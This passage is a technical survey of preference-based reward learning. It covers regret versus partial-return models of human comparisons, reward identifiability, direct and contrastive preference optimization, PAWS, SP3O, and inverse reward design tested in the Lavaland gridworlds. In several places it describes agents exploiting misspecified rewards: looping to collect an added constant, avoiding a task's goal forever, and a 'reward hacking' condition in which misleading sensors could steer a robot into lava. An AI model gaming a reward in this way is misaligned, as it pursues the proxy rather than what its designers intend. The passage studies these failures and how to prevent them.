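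If people compare partial return, the total reward in each clip, and never make mistakes, their preferences can fail to show which action is better. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 points, or a risky one that wins w points or loses 10 with equal chances. The risk is worth taking only if w is above 10. But people prefer a win to the safe result, and the safe result to a loss, whether w is 9 or 11, so their preferences don't distinguish the two cases. If they compare regret instead, they prefer the safe clip when w is 9, and both risky clips, even the loss, when w is 11. These preferences show which action is better because the person has already worked it out, so the regret model gets its advantage by leaving some of the planning to the person.

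Partial return can also fail when no chance is involved. Suppose a robot can leave a garden by one muddy step, which costs 10, or by two clean steps. In clips of a single step, a clean step beats the muddy one whether it costs 4 or 6. These comparisons therefore don't show which way out is better, since the two clean steps cost 8 in total in the first case and 12 in the second.

Here too, mistakes help by showing how large the differences are. But Knox and colleagues describe relying on mistakes of one exact form as an undesirable crutch.

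Another failure occurs in tasks that can end early, and mistakes don't help with it. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises the partial return of all segments of equal length by the same amount, so it never changes an answer. But in the task where each step loses one point, adding two points per step makes every step worth +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. This ambiguity is harmless in Drago and colleagues' setting because all their trajectories have the same length.

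A partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the task ends and fix the reward for those extra steps at zero, which rules out adding a constant to every step's reward. This assumes that people count the time after the end as worth nothing, but an owner might like a quick delivery because it frees the robot for other work.

The last failure occurs when segments are a single step long, as is common in training language models. The discount has no effect on a single reward, so it can't be inferred from people's answers. Suppose an agent must choose between one point now and two points a step later. Waiting is better only if the discount is above ½, but comparisons of single steps establish only that people prefer two points to one.

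### Which changes to a reward go unnoticed

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat such failures as cases of a general problem in which several rewards may fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They describe each source of data by its invariances, the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. They likewise describe each use of a reward, such as finding an optimal policy, by the changes that leave its result the same. A source is good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

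The table applies this test to the two models, for segments of equal length. In the last row, φ gives a number to each state and is zero once the task has ended.

| Change to the reward | Answers by partial return | Answers by regret | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Only error rates change | Only error rates change | Same |
| Raise w from 9 to 11 | Only error rates change | Change | Change |
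| Add a constant to every step | Same | Can change if the task can end early | Can change if the task can end early |
| Add φ(next state) − φ(current state) | Can change | Same | Same |

A problem arises when the optimal policies change but people's answers don't. This happens under partial return with the added constant, and also with w if people make no mistakes, but it never happens under regret. The last row is a form of reward shaping, which comparisons by regret can't reveal, but a designer who wants only an optimal policy doesn't need to know about it.

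According to Knox and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues also let people compare probability distributions over trajectories, which gives another way to learn about w, the value of a win. Someone who prefers an even gamble between a win and −10 points to a certain 0 must value the win at more than 10 points. This inference holds even if she never makes a mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from preferences between gambles in the same way. Skalse and colleagues also assume the discount is known, which removes the ambiguity in single-step comparisons.

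### The delivery study

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin was worth $1 and a roadblock cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Either one ended the task.

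The participants first learned these amounts and drove the van. Each then saw 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. Of 143 participants, they excluded 58 who did badly on a test of understanding and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

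They then used the true reward to predict the answers under each model, fitting only its scale. The last row shows a more flexible model that weights the start value, the partial return and the end value separately.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Separate weights | 0.55 |

The improvement is real but modest. The probability given to a typical answer rises from 50 per cent for the coin toss to about 54 for partial return and 56 for regret. Knox and colleagues chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

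When the weight on partial return is scaled to 1, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. Under regret, these would be 1 and −1, and under partial return, both would be 0. So people gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as regret implies, but only about half as much to where it had started.

Knox and colleagues also learned a reward from the answers under each model and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With groups of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often.

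The partial return model did this well only with specially collected data. Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 answers in which both segments of a pair always had the same number of moves before the task ended. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy 1, the policy learned under partial return scored −12.7 and the one learned under regret scored 0.999. They then collected more answers to improve the partial return result, including pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. Removing just those pairs brought the score back to −12.7. The added constant causes this failure, because without such pairs one can't tell from the answers whether an extra move costs or earns money.

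The researchers taught participants the reward to judge by, so the study tests how people turn a known reward into comparisons. This may differ from how an owner judges a robot by her own wishes.

### Knowing the best action

The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them. A chess novice may take a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder, and a program trained on her answers will learn to avoid such sacrifices. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is weaker where people have less expertise, and compare it to the usual assumption in imitation learning that human demonstrations are nearly optimal. They designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find, and regret still predicted people's answers better than total reward did.

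The learning program has a similar difficulty. To compute regret under a candidate reward, it needs the best behaviour for that reward, and the candidate changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Before learning, collect a varied set of policies, 70 in the delivery task.
2. For each policy, calculate how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick squares, it can expect to collect from each state.
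3. For any candidate reward, multiply these amounts by the reward's weights to get the value of each policy.
4. Use roughly the highest of these values in place of V*, and do the same for Q*.

They removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward so that the program would not start with the answer. Even so, the delivery reward had only six features, and finding a suitable set of policies is harder in complicated tasks. They reply that inverse reinforcement learning also began with algorithms that had to solve a whole planning problem at every step, and researchers have since made it much faster. This is a fair answer about computing time, but faster algorithms would not correct the errors of a person who misjudges the best action.

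In simulations on 100 random grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model did better than the partial return model when each learned from answers it had generated itself. But when they swapped the answers, the partial return model learned better from regret-based answers than the regret model did from answers based on partial return. A designer who wrongly assumes that people judge by regret may therefore get worse results than one who wrongly assumes that they judge by partial return.

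Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also object that a person may not know the optimal policy. In their model, she adds up the rewards in a segment and then estimates how well the policy she is watching would do from there. She would prefer a robot approaching its goal to one moving away, even if both are equally far from it on average. She only has to extrapolate from what she sees, which is easier than knowing the optimal policy. However, the model does not adjust for where the robot starts, so a robot that begins next to its goal may look better than one that has skilfully escaped from a corner. The delivery participants did adjust for the starting point, by about half as much as regret requires.

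### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask whether designers can get people to judge by whichever model the learning program assumes. They leave the person's reward alone and try to change only how she uses it to compare segments. They tested three methods on people:

- showing them the partial return or regret of each segment;
- training them to follow a particular model;
- changing only the wording of the question.

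The first two methods brought people's answers close to either model. The first is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward. Training could work in practice, but it did not transfer reliably. When people in a follow-up had to apply what they had learned to a new task, the training had no effect for one of the models. The researchers suspect that it was too tiring. Changing the question also helped, but the effects were significant only for some models in some settings.

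These results make it harder to say that people have a single way of judging. Christiano and colleagues told participants to judge only the clip itself, which discourages considering the start, so their judgments may have been closer to partial return than those of the delivery participants. If instructions matter this much, a designer has to choose the question people are asked and the preference model together.

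### When advantages are used as rewards

Many systems work well even though they assume partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both models apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums. The partial-return model sums the reward of each step, while the regret model sums each step's optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the negative of its regret. So if people judge by regret and a program fits a score to each step in the usual way, the learned score estimates the optimal advantage, even though the designer calls it a reward.

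An exact advantage makes a good reward. In every state, the best actions score 0 and all others score less, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always choosing a best action. The optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount. The agent also learns faster because it finds out about a mistake immediately. In the task where the true reward is −1 for every step, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, agents learned more efficiently from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

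The trouble again comes from a constant that the comparisons don't determine. Suppose the program adds 1.5 to every score, so that a step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Stepping away and back then gains a point, so an agent that maximizes its total score will do this forever. An agent that picks the action with the highest score still walks to the goal. A negative constant can instead make an agent end a task that it should continue.

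Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on small grid tasks. The two ways of using the scores performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted which would do better, based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. In the other two, both were close to optimal. Including segments that continue after the end of the task brought the best score in each state closer to zero, but not to zero.

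Knox and colleagues also use this account to reinterpret how developers train chatbots. A program learns a score for each reply from people's comparisons, and training then treats each reply as if it were the whole task, with a discount of 0. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns is odd, since a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those effects, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The algorithm is the same either way, but the advantage interpretation is right only if people judge a reply by where it is likely to lead. The paper's experiments can't show whether people do this, because they use simulated answers on grids.

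Unlike a reward, an advantage depends on the environment. If somebody builds a wall across the direct route to the goal, the learned score for stepping that way is still 0, and an agent that follows the scores will keep walking into the wall. An agent with the true reward of −1 per step could work out that it should go round.

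## Learning a policy from preferences without a reward

An agent that knows the advantage of every action can act well without knowing the reward. Several methods therefore learn a policy directly from comparisons. Some don't assume that a reward exists, while others assume one but don't compute it.

### Ranking actions by simulation

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, set out to learn from judgements that contain no numbers. Chess annotators, for example, mark a move as good or as a blunder without saying how good or bad it is. Such judgements don't provide enough information to learn a value for each action, but learning only the best action in each state would discard much of the information they do provide. Fürnkranz and colleagues compromised by learning a ranking of the actions in each state.

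Their method, preference-based policy iteration, needs a simulator that can start from any state. It begins with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a sample of states.
2. In each state, try each action in turn, following the current policy for the rest of the task. Each simulated run is a rollout, and the program makes several per action.
3. Compare the rollouts for each pair of actions. If one action did significantly better, record that preference.
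4. Train a label ranker, a program that takes a state and ranks the actions. Theirs has one classifier for each pair of actions and ranks the actions by the votes they receive.
5. Make the top-ranked action in each state the new policy.

Suppose the same-route owner's robot can remember its last route and initially chooses each route by coin toss. After L, the rollouts are LL and LP. She prefers LL, so the ranker learns to repeat L, and likewise to repeat P. On the first trip, both routes lead to a repeat half the time, so the ranker learns no preference between them and the robot can begin with either. The resulting policy is optimal for her, and the method finds it without using a reward.

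Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the method on two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and rocking a car back and forth to get it out of a steep valley. They compared it with an older method that learns only from states where one action is significantly better than all the others, which become rarer as the number of actions grows. With three possible forces on the cart, the older method could use 59 per cent of the sampled states, while the new one found at least one clear preference in 74 per cent. With nine forces, the figures were 27 and 78 per cent. The new method also succeeded significantly more often when there were many actions. The program used the ordinary rewards in both problems to decide which action did better, so the experiment shows the benefit of using more comparisons, not of doing without a reward.

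The second experiment had no such reward. In 2009 Zhao and colleagues had built a simulation of six months of chemotherapy, in which higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic. To use ordinary reinforcement learning, they had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the death of a patient, and they noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the numbers with three rules:

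- A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient does not.
- If the patient dies under both treatments, the two are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one is at least as good as the other only if its highest toxicity and its final tumour size are both no greater.

Fürnkranz and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients, with four possible doses each month. For each pair of doses, the program compared ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. On 200 new patients, the learned policy ranked significantly better for survival than random dosing or any fixed dose. They did not compare it with a policy trained on Zhao's numbers, so we don't know whether it would have done better than one. The simulation also has its own trade-off between tumour size and toxicity, because the risk of death depends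 on their sum. The method can learn about this trade-off from comparisons in which only one patient survives.

Counting wins has the drawback of treating all wins alike. A dose that leaves the patient slightly better off in nine pairs of rollouts but kills the patient in the tenth wins nine to one, even though the rules put survival first. In this simulation, a smaller tumour and less toxicity also lower the risk of death, so such a result is less likely.

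Fürnkranz and colleagues did not settle when a policy built from comparisons of single actions is the best overall. Total, transitive and consistent preferences are sufficient, by the existence theorem for the Direct Preference Process. But preferences from counting wins may not be transitive.

### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose ten residents share the delivery robot and rank three trajectories as follows.

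| Residents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PP | LP | LL |
| 3 | LP | LL | PP |
| 3 | LL | PP | LP |

A majority of residents prefers PP to LP (seven votes to three), LP to LL (seven to three), and LL to PP (six to four). Each resident's preferences are transitive, but the majority's form a cycle, so most residents prefer some other trajectory to whichever one the robot always follows.

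*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) describes three ways of dealing with such cycles. The first is to assume that they do not occur. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption because it gives each trajectory a score, and in any pair the trajectory with the higher score is preferred more often.

The second is to use a voting rule. Borda's rule picks the option with the highest average share of the votes, which here is PP with 55 per cent, ahead of LP with 50 and LL with 45. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair gives the same order. But the result depends on which options are listed. If the list contains two versions of LL that everybody finds equally good, LP comes first.

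The third is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In symbols, π has this property if

P(π′ beats π) ≤ ½ for every policy π′,

where a tie counts as half a win. To find it for the residents, let the robot produce PP, LP and LL with probabilities p, q and r. Its chances of winning a randomly chosen resident's vote are

- against PP: 0.5p + 0.3q + 0.6r;
- against LP: 0.7p + 0.5q + 0.3r;
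- against LL: 0.4p + 0.7q + 0.5r.

All three equal ½ when p = 0.4, q = 0.2 and r = 0.4. The robot can produce this mixture by crossing the lawn on the first trip with probability 0.6. If it has crossed once, it crosses again with probability 2/3, and otherwise it stays on the pavement.

With finitely many deterministic policies, such a mixture always exists. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the one whose trajectory gets the vote wins, each player has a best mixture by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Because the game is the same for both players, that mixture wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own choice.

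Self-play finds the mixture without solving equations. In each round, the agent produces several trajectories with its current policy. People compare them in pairs, or a model trained on people's answers predicts which of two trajectories they would choose. Each trajectory's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the agent makes high-scoring trajectories more likely.

If the robot starts with an equal mixture, PP wins 53 per cent of the time, LP 50 and LL 47, so PP becomes more likely. LL then wins more often, because it beats PP, and as LL becomes more common, LP gains in turn. The policy keeps circling the solution, but with small enough steps, its average over all rounds comes as close to the solution as the designer likes. Nash methods often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty damps the circling so that the latest policy also settles, though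 at a point somewhat closer to the reference than the solution is.

These methods use no reward. A trajectory's share of wins works like a reward within one round, but it can change in the next because the competing trajectories have changed.

The mixture is a modest solution, because on every delivery the robot still follows a trajectory that most residents would exchange for another, and the votes do not reflect how strongly anyone feels. Weng suggests that comparing policies by their chance of winning is suitable for competitions and for tasks that an agent faces only a few times, where a long-run average may matter less.

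### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization in 2023, and it became a common way to train language models on comparisons. It has no separate reward model, but its derivation starts from a reward.

Let x be a prompt, y a response and r(x, y) a hidden reward. The aim is to find a policy π with a high expected reward that stays close to a reference policy π₀, usually the language model before this training. For each prompt, the policy should maximize

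Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π, π₀).

The sum runs over all responses, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how much it costs to move away from π₀. Now define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

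The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. The chance that a person prefers y to y′ is therefore the logistic function of

β ln[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − β ln[π*(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)].

Training replaces π* with the policy being learned and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the answers. This takes one round of ordinary supervised learning, with no reward network and no reinforcement learning.

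The reward appears in the objective and the Bradley–Terry model, then drops out of the formula. It remains implicit in the policy, because β ln(π/π₀) recovers it up to a constant for each prompt. This is why the subtitle of the 2023 paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Because the policy still implies a reward, the method cannot represent the residents' cycle.

Suppose that, for a single trip by the lawn robot, the owner prefers the pavement to the lawn 73 per cent of the time and the reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The difference in reward is 1. With β = 1, the trained robot takes the pavement with probability 0.73, matching how often the owner chooses it. With β = ½, the probability rises to 0.88. If the owner always chooses the pavement, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the lawn approaches zero, so β no longer keeps the robot near its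 reference policy.

The derivation also works for tasks with several steps if we treat a whole trajectory as one response. If the same-route owner's hidden reward is 1 for a repeat and 0 otherwise, the reference robot chooses each route by a coin toss, and β is 1, then the trained robot repeats its route with probability 0.73. This works even though she has no Markov reward, as long as the policy remembers the first trip.

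Assmus and colleagues point out that this extension requires an environment without chance and trajectories that all start from the same state. When chance is involved, the formula for π* makes lucky trajectories more probable. In the sprinkler example, it would require more of the crossings to leave the sprinkler intact, but the robot can choose only whether to cross.

### Contrastive preference learning

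Hejna and colleagues avoided this restriction with contrastive preference learning, which assumes that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones. The policy then has to match advantages, which measure how good the agent's decisions are rather than how they turn out.

Suppose the agent maximizes its total reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy of its choice at each step. The argument of the previous derivation applies again, with Q*(s, a) in place of the reward. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). If we define V*(s) as α ln Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/α), summed over the actions, this becomes

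π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/α).

So the advantage equals α ln π*(a|s), a relationship that Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, also use. (Q* and V* here include the bonus, so even the best action has an advantage slightly below zero.) Under the regret model, the chance of preferring segment A to segment B is the logistic function of

α Σ ln π(a|s) over the steps of A − α Σ ln π(a|s) over the steps of B.

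As in direct preference optimization, the designer fits the policy directly to the answers, but here the two segments can start from different states and chance can affect what happens in them. For the agent that can step towards or away from its goal, people preferred two steps towards it with probability 0.98 under the regret model. A policy fitted to those answers with α = 1 steps towards the goal with probability 0.88.

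This also removes the unknown constant that made some agents go in loops when designers used learned advantages as rewards. Adding 1.5 to every advantage, for example, would multiply every probability by the same number, so the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

Contrastive preference learning still assumes a reward, since regret is defined in terms of one. But the reward is harder to recover than in direct preference optimization, because computing it from the advantages requires knowledge of the environment. The policy, like the advantages, is therefore specific to the environment it was learned for.

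### Weighting whole segments

Preferences between segments only partly determine the scores of single steps. Suppose an owner prefers a clip in which the robot crosses the lawn and rings the doorbell to one in which it takes the pavement and leaves without ringing. A high score for ringing would explain this preference, but so would a high score for crossing the lawn. Taranovic and colleagues argue that many methods fail here because they train scores using their sums over segments, then rely on the score of each step.

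PAWS first learns advantages from comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It then gives each recorded segment a weight of

w = exp(A/λ),

where A is the segment's total advantage, and trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to these weights. Every action in a segment gets the same weight, so the method never uses the score of a single step.

A small λ makes the policy imitate only a few segments, while a large λ makes it imitate good and bad segments almost equally. The designer uses the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to set λ, where w is each segment's weight. For example, two segments with total advantages of 2 and 0 have an effective sample size of about 1.3 when λ is 1.

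Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated robot arm. The recordings came from four policies of different quality, and the best of them supplied the preferences. The table shows average success rates as percentages, each taken from the best stretch of training.

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS with a transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
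| PAWS with a simpler network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| Preference Transformer, which learns a reward | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Imitating all the recordings | 46.2 | 57.3 |

The most direct evidence for their argument comes from a version that learns advantages in the same way but weights each step separately. With 500 preferences, it succeeded only 63 per cent of the time with the transformer and 67 per cent with the simpler network. In another test, they kept the learned advantages fixed but shortened the segments used to train the policy from 64 steps to 8, and the success rate fell from 78 to 64 per cent.

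The data suited the method, however, because each segment came from a single policy, so its actions tended to be all good or all bad. Taranovic and colleagues expect that separate weights would do better if good and bad actions were mixed at random. They also state that both versions of PAWS beat every alternative on four further tasks with simulated walking robots, but their results contradict this. On one of these tasks, with 50 preferences, the version with the simpler network scored 810, while plain imitation scored 1,019.

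They also collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people on two of the robot-arm tasks. PAWS opened a door in up to 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 77 per cent for the best alternative, but its lead at pressing a button was within the margin of error.

PAWS learns an explicit score for each step but has no reward model. Like contrastive preference learning, it leaves the reward implicit by assuming that people judge by regret.

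### New comparisons at every update

PAWS learns from a fixed set of recordings. SP3O, by Assmus and colleagues, collects new comparisons throughout training. As described earlier, it assumes that people judge a segment by its rewards and by how well they expect the current policy to do from there. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy produces trajectories, which the program cuts into segments and pairs at random.
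2. Evaluators compare each pair many times.
3. The program turns the share of wins into a difference in value, D, by inverting the logistic function.
4. It makes the actions in the better segments more likely, in proportion to D, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the segments come from the current policy, the average update points in the same direction as if it were based on the value of the whole task. The proof assumes that the evaluators estimate the future correctly. If their estimates can be wrong by up to ν, and they watch N steps in segments of length L, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

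√(L ln(2/δ)/N) / (1 − γ) + γᴸ⁻¹ν.

Here γ is the discount factor. Longer segments reduce the second term because the estimate of the future is discounted more, but they increase the first because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. In a simulated running task, the best length did increase with N.

SP3O was compared with three other methods that have no reward model, on three simulated robots with 100 runs per setting. On the longest tasks, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one of the segment lengths tested. But the program gave the simulated evaluators the actual rewards from the rest of the trajectory, so they did not have to estimate the future. The experiments also used far more answers than people could supply. In a task of 1,000 steps with segments of 20, each update used 2,250 pairs and 50 answers per pair, or more than 11 million answers over 100 updates.

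In a second test, Assmus and colleagues trained GPT-J, an older language model with six billion parameters, to write less toxic text. Each pair needed only one automatic judgement, made by a toxicity classifier that compared single sentences. SP3O did better than a version of direct preference optimization that collects new comparisons during training, and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. Lengthening the texts made toxicity fall faster under SP3O but more slowly under the other two methods.

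SP3O never fits a reward, but D estimates a difference in hidden rewards. If the residents voted on the lawn trajectories, their three values of D would contradict one another, because they would imply that each trajectory in the cycle has a higher hidden reward than the next.

### Learning a new task from a few comparisons

All these methods start from scratch on every task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on comparisons from many tasks. The transformer then takes a few comparisons from a new task as input and infers what to do without further training.

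When the comparisons concern single actions, Dong and colleagues use the loss from direct preference optimization with a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random. The reference policy then cancels out, leaving the loss that contrastive preference learning uses for one-step segments. This loss depends only on the ratio between the two actions' probabilities. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.8 and 0.2, although the first puts 90 per cent of its probability on other actions. Dong and colleagues therefore multiply the log-probability of the rejected action by a number below 1, which makes the loss lower for the second policy.

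When the comparisons concern whole trajectories, a second network learns a reward from them. The program labels each step with this reward and passes the data to an existing method that needs rewards. Dong and colleagues call their approach reward-free because the learner never sees the true reward, but only the version for single actions avoids learning a reward. That version's derivation, like that of direct preference optimization, still assumes a hidden score for each action.

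Both versions were tested with new goals on two tasks: finding an unknown goal in a dark room and reaching a target with a robot arm. In the dark room, the version for single actions matched a method trained with rewards and correct actions only when the comparisons given for the new task came from good behaviour. With the robot arm, it did better than that method throughout. However, the simulated answers favoured whichever action had the higher optimal advantage, so each answer contained information about the best way to finish the task. The version for whole trajectories did not get this information and did less well, though with the robot arm it still beat a standard algorithm that had practised each new task for 1,000 episodes with the true reward.

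## Inverse reward design and the written reward as evidence

Many designers still write a reward by hand instead of learning one from comparisons. They adjust it until the robot behaves well wherever they test it, and the robot then maximizes the same reward everywhere else. This reward is called a proxy because it may differ from what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the proxy as evidence about the designer's preferences and interpret it based on where she tested it.

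"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on ground that has only grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava. Her reward assigns lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in all of Alice's tests, so the tests are not evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

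### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts:

1. a true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly;
2. a training environment;
3. a set of proxy rewards that she can choose from;
4. an agent model, which gives the distribution over trajectories that each proxy would produce in the training environment.

The designer looks for the proxy whose trajectories score highest under the true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot has to infer which of a set of candidate rewards is the true one, given the training environment, the agent model, the set of proxies and the one the designer chose.

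Singh and colleagues formalized the reward design problem in 2010 because an agent with limited abilities may do better with a reward that differs from its designer's real aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer has limited abilities. Their method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but the robot observes a written reward rather than behaviour.

Every reward in their model is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes taken or lawns crossed. Let w be the true weights, v the weights of the proxy, and F(v) the average features of the trajectories that v produces in the training environment. The expected true reward of that behaviour is w·F(v), the sum of each feature times its true weight. The designer chooses v with probability

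P(v | w) = exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·F(v′)) over all the proxies v′ she could have chosen. A proxy is therefore more probable the better its behaviour in training scores under the true reward. The number β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief after seeing the proxy is

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w).

Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip in training, either over the lawn in one minute or along the pavement in two. The true reward is −1 per minute, plus a lawn weight that is either 0 or −3 with equal prior probability. The designer can choose between two proxies, one for each route, and picks the one that sends the robot along the pavement. With β = 1, she would make this choice with probability 0.27 if the lawn weight were 0 and 0.88 if it were −3. The probability that the weight is −3 therefore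 rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

The pavement trip is worth −2 under both hypotheses, so exp(β w·F(v)) is the same for both. Their likelihoods can therefore differ only through Z(w), which depends on the other trips the designer could have obtained by writing a different reward.

### Approximating the normalizing term

Z(w) is also the hardest part to compute. It has a term for every possible proxy, and finding each term means solving a planning problem. The robot needs a separate Z(w) for every candidate w.

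Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample and adds the candidate w itself to it. (The published formula leaves out the exponential in the added term, which looks like a misprint.) The other replaces Z(w) with

(Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β,

where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ in the training environment and φ(ξ) gives a trajectory's features. This is the normalizing term of a standard method for inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, pretends that it watched β demonstrations of that behaviour, and infers a reward from them. With β = 1, the lawn calculation comes out the same, because each proxy there corresponds to exactly one trajectory.

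### A flowerbed that was not in training

Now suppose the training garden had no flowerbed, and the designer's proxy gives flowerbeds a weight of 0. The true weight is 0 or −10, with equal prior probability.

No proxy could make the robot cross a flowerbed in training, so the flowerbed feature is zero in F(v) for every v. The flowerbed weight therefore has no effect on w·F(v) or on any term of Z(w). The proxy is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the robot still assigns each a probability of one half.

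In a new garden, the robot can cross a flowerbed in one minute or go round it in two. The table gives the reward of each route under three ways of planning.

| Planning rule | Across the bed | Round the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the proxy literally | −1 | −2 |
| Use the average of the two weights | −6 | −2 |
| Assume the worse weight | −11 | −2 |

The literal robot crosses the bed and the other two go round. Maximizing the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weight, and here the average is low enough that the robot avoids the bed. If the probability of −10 were only 5 per cent, crossing would have an expected reward of −1.5, and the robot that uses averages would cross while the robot that assumes the worse weight would still go round.

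Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason. The robot draws a set of candidate weights from its belief and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. The protection depends on which weights the robot draws. If −10 has a probability of 5 per cent and the robot draws 20 candidates, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them includes it.

The robot can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step. In preliminary tests, the stepwise version avoided lava much more reliably, probably because a whole-trajectory worst case needs a single sampled reward function that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain, while the stepwise version can use a different one for each.

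Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If we score both routes relative to crossing the bed, crossing scores 0 whatever the flowerbed weight is. Going round scores −1 if the weight is 0 and +9 if it is −10. Its worst case is therefore −1, so the robot crosses the bed, even though neither the preferences nor the beliefs have changed. In the preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average features of the robot's behaviour in training. In the flowerbed example, this reference point makes the robot go round, as the owner wants, because the robot never crossed a bed in training.

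### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on Lavaland, a set of small grid maps. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and there were four conditions:

- **Side effects.** The robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava.
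- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each reported grass, dirt or target, and they always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava feature and saw each cell as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
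- **Classifier.** The observations were the same, but a program first classified each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy assigned a reward to each class.

Robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. In the reward-hacking condition, they went to a target on which both sensors agreed, because a reward that relied on the other sensor would have explained the training behaviour equally well. Results were similar with raw observations and with a ready-made lava feature. The classifier condition was much harder for every method because the classifier often misclassified at least one lava cell as the target.

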